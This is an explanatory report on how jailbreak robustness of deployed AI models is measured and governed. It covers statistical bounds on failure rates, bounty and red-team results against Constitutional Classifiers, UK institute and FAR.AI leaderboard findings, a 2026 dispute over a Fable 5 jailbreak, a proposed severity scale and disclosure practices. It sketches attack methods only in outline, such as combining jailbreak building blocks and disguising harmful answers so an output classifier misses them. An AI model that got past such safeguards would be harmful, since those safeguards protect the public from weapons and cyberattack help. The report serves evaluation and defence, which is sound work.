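These limits hold for inputs from a stated source, and an attacker can choose a different source. Suppose a model fails on 0.3% of test prompts. If an attacker makes the failing prompts 333 times as common as in the test, the model will fail almost every time, even though the 0.3% figure is still correct for the test distribution. Finding one reliable jailbreak and sending it repeatedly has the same effect.

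The conversation certificates depend heavily on this choice. For gpt-oss-120b, the range for random questions with jailbreaks lies entirely below the range for questions that adapt to refusals. The jailbreaks were the weakest of the four methods against gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4, but the strongest against DeepSeek-R1. A developer who tested with only one method could greatly underestimate the risk. Chaudhary and colleagues say their certificates describe "average-case behavior", because they don't draw their prompts from the worst cases.

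Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because the defender adds the noise and so controls the distribution being sampled. With jailbreaks, testers can only guess how attackers will search. FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate, for example, assumes a random search.

Testers can account for adaptive attackers by sampling whole attacks instead of single prompts. They specify how the attacker reacts to each answer and count each conversation as one success or failure. The resulting limit on the attack success rate applies to anyone who follows that strategy, but not to someone who thinks of a better one.

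Some methods make no assumption about where the inputs come from. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run average loss even if the inputs change. The system becomes more cautious after it observes failures. That may be good enough for rude answers, but controlling the average offers little protection if the first failure is a working recipe for a weapon.

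### Dependent tests, new versions and fallible judges

The 0.3% limit also requires 1,000 independent tests. Suppose testers try 50 requests 20 times each, and the attempts on any one request always have the same result. They then have only 50 separate pieces of evidence, and a run with no failures gives a limit of 5.8%. Real attempts usually fall between full independence and identical results. As a simple check for repeated attacks, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many of the model's responses were different.

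Choosing among several models or versions creates a different error. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 0.3% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass 1,000 tests without a failure. It would be misleading to report with 95% confidence that this version's failure rate is below about 0.3%. The developer can correct for the choice by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 versions, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.6%.

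The limit applies only to the version that testers sampled. An update can raise or lower the failure rate, so testers should restart the count of clean tests after each one. Restarting is expensive for products that change every few weeks, but further training can undo earlier robustness, as it did for the open model Tulu 3.

Testers must also know which attempts succeeded. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. With such a judge, 1,000 apparently clean attempts give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.39% instead of 0.3%, provided the judge is equally likely to miss every kind of jailbreak. If it always misses one kind, the test gives no information about that kind. False alarms also distort the count, especially when real failures are rare.

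The usual confidence intervals ignore errors made by the automated judge that labels each answer. Chaudhary and colleagues' bias detector agreed with people in only 76% of cases for the gender prompts, so their certificates bound how often the detector finds bias, which may differ considerably from how often people would. More samples would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the detector's errors. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by manually reviewing every answer that their automated judge flagged.

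### What safety-critical systems can achieve

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices. They regard a guarantee that failures never occur as infeasible in practice, because nobody can foresee everything that such a system will encounter. They aim instead for a statistical guarantee of the form

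P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

Here "error" is the system's failure rate on the inputs it receives in operation, ε is the highest acceptable rate, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. If the tests represented real operation, 1,000 independent tests without a failure would give an ε of 0.3% and a δ of 5%.

Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a neural network to achieve a useful guarantee alone, because failures are too easy to find. They propose adding a runtime monitor, a second program that compares each new input with groups of past inputs. The monitor accepts the network's decision if the network handled similar inputs correctly, and rejects it if the network got them wrong. Engineers then need to estimate how often the network is right within each group and how often new inputs will fall into a known group, and to measure how much useful work the monitor allows.

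The paper leaves combining these two estimates into one guarantee to future work, so "achievable" still describes a goal rather than a finished method. The approach is most plausible where conditions change slowly and nobody is trying to cause a failure. A hospital can reasonably use last month's patients to predict the cases a medical device will handle next month. A public chatbot's operator has less reason to rely on last month's prompts, because users may start copying a new jailbreak the day someone posts it.

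## Tests of deployed models by red teams, bounties and public rankings

Laboratory researchers usually attack a single model or filter. A commercial chatbot combines refusal training, filters and account monitoring, and field testers attack all these layers together, as deployed.

Products differ in how much they rely on outer filters and how much on the model's own refusals. In July 2026, FAR.AI sent 360 harmful requests to four leading models, ten times each, without any jailbreak. Claude Fable 5's outer filters blocked every attempt before the model generated anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but almost none about chemistry, so the model had to refuse those itself. Timm and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one of the 360 requests, and Fable 5 to none. Testing either model in a laboratory without its filters could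 easily have given a wrong estimate of the product's safety.

Field tests can also expose faults in how a company has connected the layers. During one test of Anthropic's filters, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The filter had correctly flagged the answers, but the surrounding software still sent up to 128 more tokens.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Those filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, are unusually well documented, from the first prototype to a version built for everyday use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and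 answers for each category. The team then translates and rewords the examples and adds known styles of jailbreak.

Two classifiers learn from this material. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token as the model writes it, stopping the answer if the score rises too high. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

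Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty that offered rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 people actively took part. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak got answers to all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product.

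Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that needed less compute, using many more categories of harmless content. On a fixed set of automated attacks, the jailbreak success rate was 86% for a model with only refusal training and 4.4% with the classifiers added. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase that could be due to chance, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. Both increases are acceptable, but the bounty hunters had attacked the earlier prototype, so the best evidence of robustness comes from a system that was impractical to deploy.

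A public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, Anthropic could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

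In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises stronger safeguards for models that reach its threshold for help with such weapons. When it launched a second bounty, Anthropic described the classifiers as part of the protections that would help it meet this requirement, known as the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. It first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Later testing showed that attackers could exploit the output classifier because it read answers without the questions. They could have the model disguise a harmful answer so that it looked harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. In their final version, a very small detector reads the main model's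 internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The table counts an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
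| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal detector, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest design adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with about 24% for the oldest. The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the rounds.

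No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. No participant had found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the bounty then did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore little evidence of how a system would hold up against attackers who are better equipped than the participants.

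Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute works with leading developers to attack their safeguards, often before release, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a rise in the time needed to find one, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, but this comes from tests of just two leading systems, both concerning biological misuse. An already public attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack.

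A comparison of two systems can't establish a trend for the whole industry, and the institute's other results vary widely. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, jailbreaking took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. In a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a developer can't expect a more intelligent model to be harder to jailbreak. The institute attributes most of the progress to the money and work that companies put into safeguards.

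The institute's testers have advantages that few criminals could match. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some enforcement measures during the tests. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer. But the institute has limited time for each model, while a hostile government could assign a team to one model for months.

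The institute's 2026 findings concern cyberattacks more than biology. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that the institute could not verify the final version.

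GPT-5.6 did no better before its launch. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking ability. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release, but more jailbreaks probably remained, since the testers had found a new one in each round.

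Automation could reduce the human time required. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### FAR.AI's ranking

The institute's published results mostly omit the models' names, and its attacks differ between systems. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard names the models and applies the same attacks to each. Timm and colleagues built their 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations from 67 building blocks, collected mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums.

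The 360 harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 in each. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and half are openly malicious. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped it from a domain if it worked on fewer than half. The team then tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

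| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, which fits the UK institute's view that developers defend this domain best. But the automated judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. If they missed a third of every kind, a method that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. They must have missed some kinds less often than others, because ten expert combinations passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3. The biology result is still weaker evidence than the result for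 cyberattacks, where the judges missed only 11%.

The team checked the judges against 600 answers that people had labelled and found that the judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. None of the labelled answers from the two strongest models, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, was a real jailbreak, so the judges' miss rate on those models is unknown.

The figures of $58 and $278 are simply the money spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This doesn't work when the number is zero, so the team estimated a lower bound from an imaginary attacker. This attacker tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and pays for a full test of 103 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed. The expected cost is roughly

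price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried per success,

with a correction for combinations that are nearly the same. To fill in the last factor for a clean run, the team used the usual 95% limit and assumed three successes in place of zero. For 1,000 combinations, that means one success in about 333.

The $14,200 result is an average, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If one combination in 333 succeeds on average, someone who tried only 100 would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which should give different limits for models with different prices. The limit should rise sharply if the attacker skips the cheap first test, because each failed combination would then cost about 13 times as much. Yet the published limit is $14,200 for both models, with or without that test. It is safest to treat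 the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The ranking is more certain. The same calculation gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains other than biology, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models also stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions. F5 (2026), a security company with its own monthly ranking, likewise placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security among the new models in August.

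FAR.AI turned its attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of the attacks reliably gets harmful help from it. A model that fails is behind its competitors, because the attacks are easy to obtain and other companies already use defences that stop them. The standard does not cover adaptive attacks, models that use tools, or harms outside the five domains, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the ranking as only a floor.

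The results for GPT-5.5 show how far attackers can exceed that floor. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours, but FAR.AI found none in any domain. OpenAI may have blocked the institute's attack by the time FAR.AI ran its tests. Still, a company that relied only on FAR.AI's result could have released the model with a weakness that a skilled team could find in a working day.

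FAR.AI's dollar figures also include only the price of the queries, not the risk of being caught. A real attacker who sends thousands of requests about nerve agents may lose the account. The UK institute tested OpenAI's models with some enforcement turned off, and Anthropic did not update its classifiers during its public demonstration. Account monitoring may be the main difference between a deployed product and a laboratory model, but these tests provide almost no evidence of how well it works.

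### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that sets standards for AI testing, scores a model's safety on ordinary harmful prompts, repeats the test with publicly known jailbreaks, and reports the difference as the "Resilience Gap". *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives results for 39 text models from version 0.5 of the test. Their scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points with the jailbreaks, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. Five models that also accept images lost an average of 25.27 points.

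The benchmark covers more kinds of harm than FAR.AI's, including violent crime, and produces records that an auditor can inspect. But a difference between two scores can mislead. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a larger gap than one that falls from 60% to 55%, but it is safer in both tests. An average also doesn't show whether any single method works on most requests in a dangerous domain.

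MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* withholds the names of the systems tested, so customers can't use the results to choose a product. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, objects that such benchmarks test single messages and so understate what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly. MLCommons planned public leaderboards and a more accurate judge for version 1.0, due in early 2026.

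### What developers report

Developers publish their own safeguard results in announcements and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says in the system card that it retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as possibly high-risk.

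The 59% doesn't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents the figure as a measure of the model's own refusals, so the filters around the model may have stopped many of the attacks it didn't refuse. The two groups also used different attacks, and OpenAI doesn't say how hard its own were. Outsiders can conclude that Astra resists OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but they can't tell how it would do in FAR.AI's tests.

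System cards also show how a company connects test results to its safety policy. OpenAI classed all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger. It judged its safeguards sufficient, even though the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round.

Part of OpenAI's justification, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-5.6*, is that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps" and that the safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument about weapons. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a process is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation, because a method that works at one step will probably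 work at the others. The argument is stronger for barriers that a jailbreak doesn't remove, such as an account ban or the difficulty of the laboratory work.

### How long a clean result lasts

A field test that finds no failures supports a claim about attackers who resemble the testers in skill, tools and effort. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which implies, with 95% confidence, that similar testers would find one at most once every 580 hours or so on average. One person working full time would need more than three months to put in 580 hours, while the 339 people in Anthropic's public demonstration together put in that many in about a day.

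The hours also measure the time needed to discover an attack, which has to be done only once. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and the UK institute used one in its 10-minute test. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore invalidate a claim based on thousands of hours of testing, at least for attackers who have seen it.

A new technique can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues published their results in January 2026, and the following month the UK institute announced its automated attack on the best-defended systems. New versions of a model also make old results unreliable. Expert testers found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, while the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

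Models and attack methods change every few months, so a test result from the previous year gives a company little basis for its safety claims. Rerunning old attacks after each update, as OpenAI does, can show whether a repaired weakness has returned, but finding new weaknesses requires new attacks.

Temporary protection can still be worthwhile. The UK institute points out that a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so someone will eventually offer it in a poorly protected model. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point, giving governments time to prepare, for example by securing computer networks before attackers gain the same tools.

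## A case: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak. The company and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they had no accepted scale for measuring its severity. Anthropic proposed one when the model returned.

### The order of 12 June

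On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public.

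Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

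On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

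Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the US or to any foreign national inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

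Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a power over emerging technologies that, according to one expert, the Commerce Department had never used. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

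### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that this is everyday defensive work, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

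More worryingly, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But when the company tried the same task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models also found the flaws. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". It argues that Amazon's technique got past the filters only within this margin and didn't reach anything dangerous.

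David Sacks, a White House adviser, saw the jailbreak as a breach of the barrier between ordinary users and a cyberweapon. In his account, a trusted partner of both sides found it, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's view that such a bypass was almost certain to be serious. There were also reports that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

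The technical evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company itself, which ran the comparison with other models and chose Moussouris as a reader. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their argument that other models could reproduce the results. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. A government official told Axios that other models were less of a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That would justify singling out Fable 5 only if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's abilities. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and Sacks described it as a way past the barrier between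 the two models. But neither account gives an example of something weaker models couldn't do, whereas Anthropic and Moussouris both describe what the researchers obtained and deny that it was dangerous.

SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 soon after its release and to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity and chemistry. On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, and FAR.AI found none in its July tests.

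In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix one jailbreak, which is a much smaller demand than unbreakable safeguards. But if one narrow bypass justifies withdrawing a model, a developer must prevent every bypass to keep its model available. Anthropic responded as if the order set this standard. It suspected that no developer could currently achieve "perfect jailbreak resistance", and it believed that applying the standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The first claim fits the impossibility theorems and the UK institute's record of breaking every system it had tested.

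### Why the government lifted the order

The administration gave at least two conditions for ending the restrictions. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A patch would meet the first condition but would not affect the second.

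On 26 June, the Commerce Department let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick noted in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

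By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The filter also wrongly blocks more routine coding and debugging requests, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this holds back defenders while attackers carry on with other models.

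Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention such a check. The figure covers only that one technique.

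Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, to notify it of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. They allowed the model back while Anthropic was openly predicting that people would find more jailbreaks.

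Generalising from this case is risky because Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic also had a reason to cooperate whatever it thought of the jailbreak, because it had a planned stock market listing to protect.

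### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

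A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
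| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another.

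The option to raise the level matters because adding the scores can hide a serious danger. A technique that gives experts a devastating new ability may still have a modest total if it is narrow, laborious and secret.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a simple database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

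Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw that allowed attackers to take over a widely used software component called Log4j. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, and no other tool could have, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it. The second jailbreak is therefore only CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

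By the same rule, Amazon's finding would start at CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Security teams already rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* separates base metrics, which stay constant over time and for all users, from metrics for current threats and for a particular user's situation. Oracle gives Log4Shell a base score of 10.0 under the previous version of CVSS. That score is still valid because a server running the faulty software is as exposed now as it was in 2021. The CJS level, by contrast, falls to zero because it measures how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

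If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the baseline shifts and jailbreaks of similar models become less severe on the CJS scale, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each rating may be correct, yet severity ratings overall could fall while attackers as a whole become more capable.

People have also misused CVSS scores. For years, US federal agencies used them to set repair deadlines, although they don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that policy with a decision method that considers more context. Resilient Cyber expects a similar problem with the CJS scale, because the scale leaves out what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

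Some of the axes are also hard to measure. An assessor scoring capability gain has to know what every widely available tool can do, and that changes with each new model. Discoverability is partly a guess about what other people will find, and a secret technique becomes fully discoverable as soon as someone posts it.

### Who should assign the score

Anthropic's draft explains how to score a jailbreak but doesn't specify who should do it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers who grade their own jailbreaks have a reason to underrate them, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has found that they listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetables for repairs. Under the CJS framework, a low score could also justify a slower response. Anthropic promises to start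 deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only after someone has confirmed the severity.

Resilient Cyber proposes giving the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that project.

CNAS would have the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on models from across the industry. They would then grade each one by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the method. The response could range from a patch to cutting off public access. This removes the developer's conflict of interest, but a government in a dispute with a developer also has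 a conflict of interest. If officials had been required to test other models, they would at least have had to answer the main question about Fable 5 before the order.

Working on the draft doesn't commit Amazon, Microsoft or Google to using it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a shared framework as only "beginning to emerge" and urged other developers to join in and extend the work to other catastrophic risks.

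### Reporting jailbreaks safely

Any scale is of little use if researchers have nowhere to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

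Even companies with reporting routes often restrict what researchers may say afterwards. Anthropic requires everyone in its model safety bounty programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its new channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, announced with the model's return, is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without such an agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though the company pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's order, arguing that biological and chemical jailbreaks are no less dangerous than cyber ones.

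They want every developer to accept reports year-round, publish its grading rules, and have an independent expert hear appeals. Non-disclosure agreements could still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers should be free to alert governments and other developers, and to describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a set period has passed.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify all affected developers at once, and publish how long each developer took to respond. Software security has had a similar institution, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's existing process. Developers can still choose not to take part.

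## Safety cases: combining the evidence into one argument

The dispute over Fable 5 was about a single jailbreak. A developer deciding whether to release a model has much more to consider, which may include a proof about the software around the model, a sampled failure rate for a filter, thousands of hours of red-teaming and a plan for monitoring accounts. None of these alone shows that the system is safe. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

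A safety case divides one top claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. A company might claim, for example, that its email assistant will not send private files to strangers. That claim could rest on the claims that the interpreter enforces the sharing policy, that engineers have labelled every place where outsiders can write, and that customers are running the version the engineers checked. A machine-checked proof could support the claim about the interpreter, while the claim about labels would need an inspection of the product. The company should also state which events would make the argument lapse, such as a new tool or an update to the interpreter.

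### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992 and for railways in 1994. They are also common in aviation. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming the arguments and evidence for each goal.

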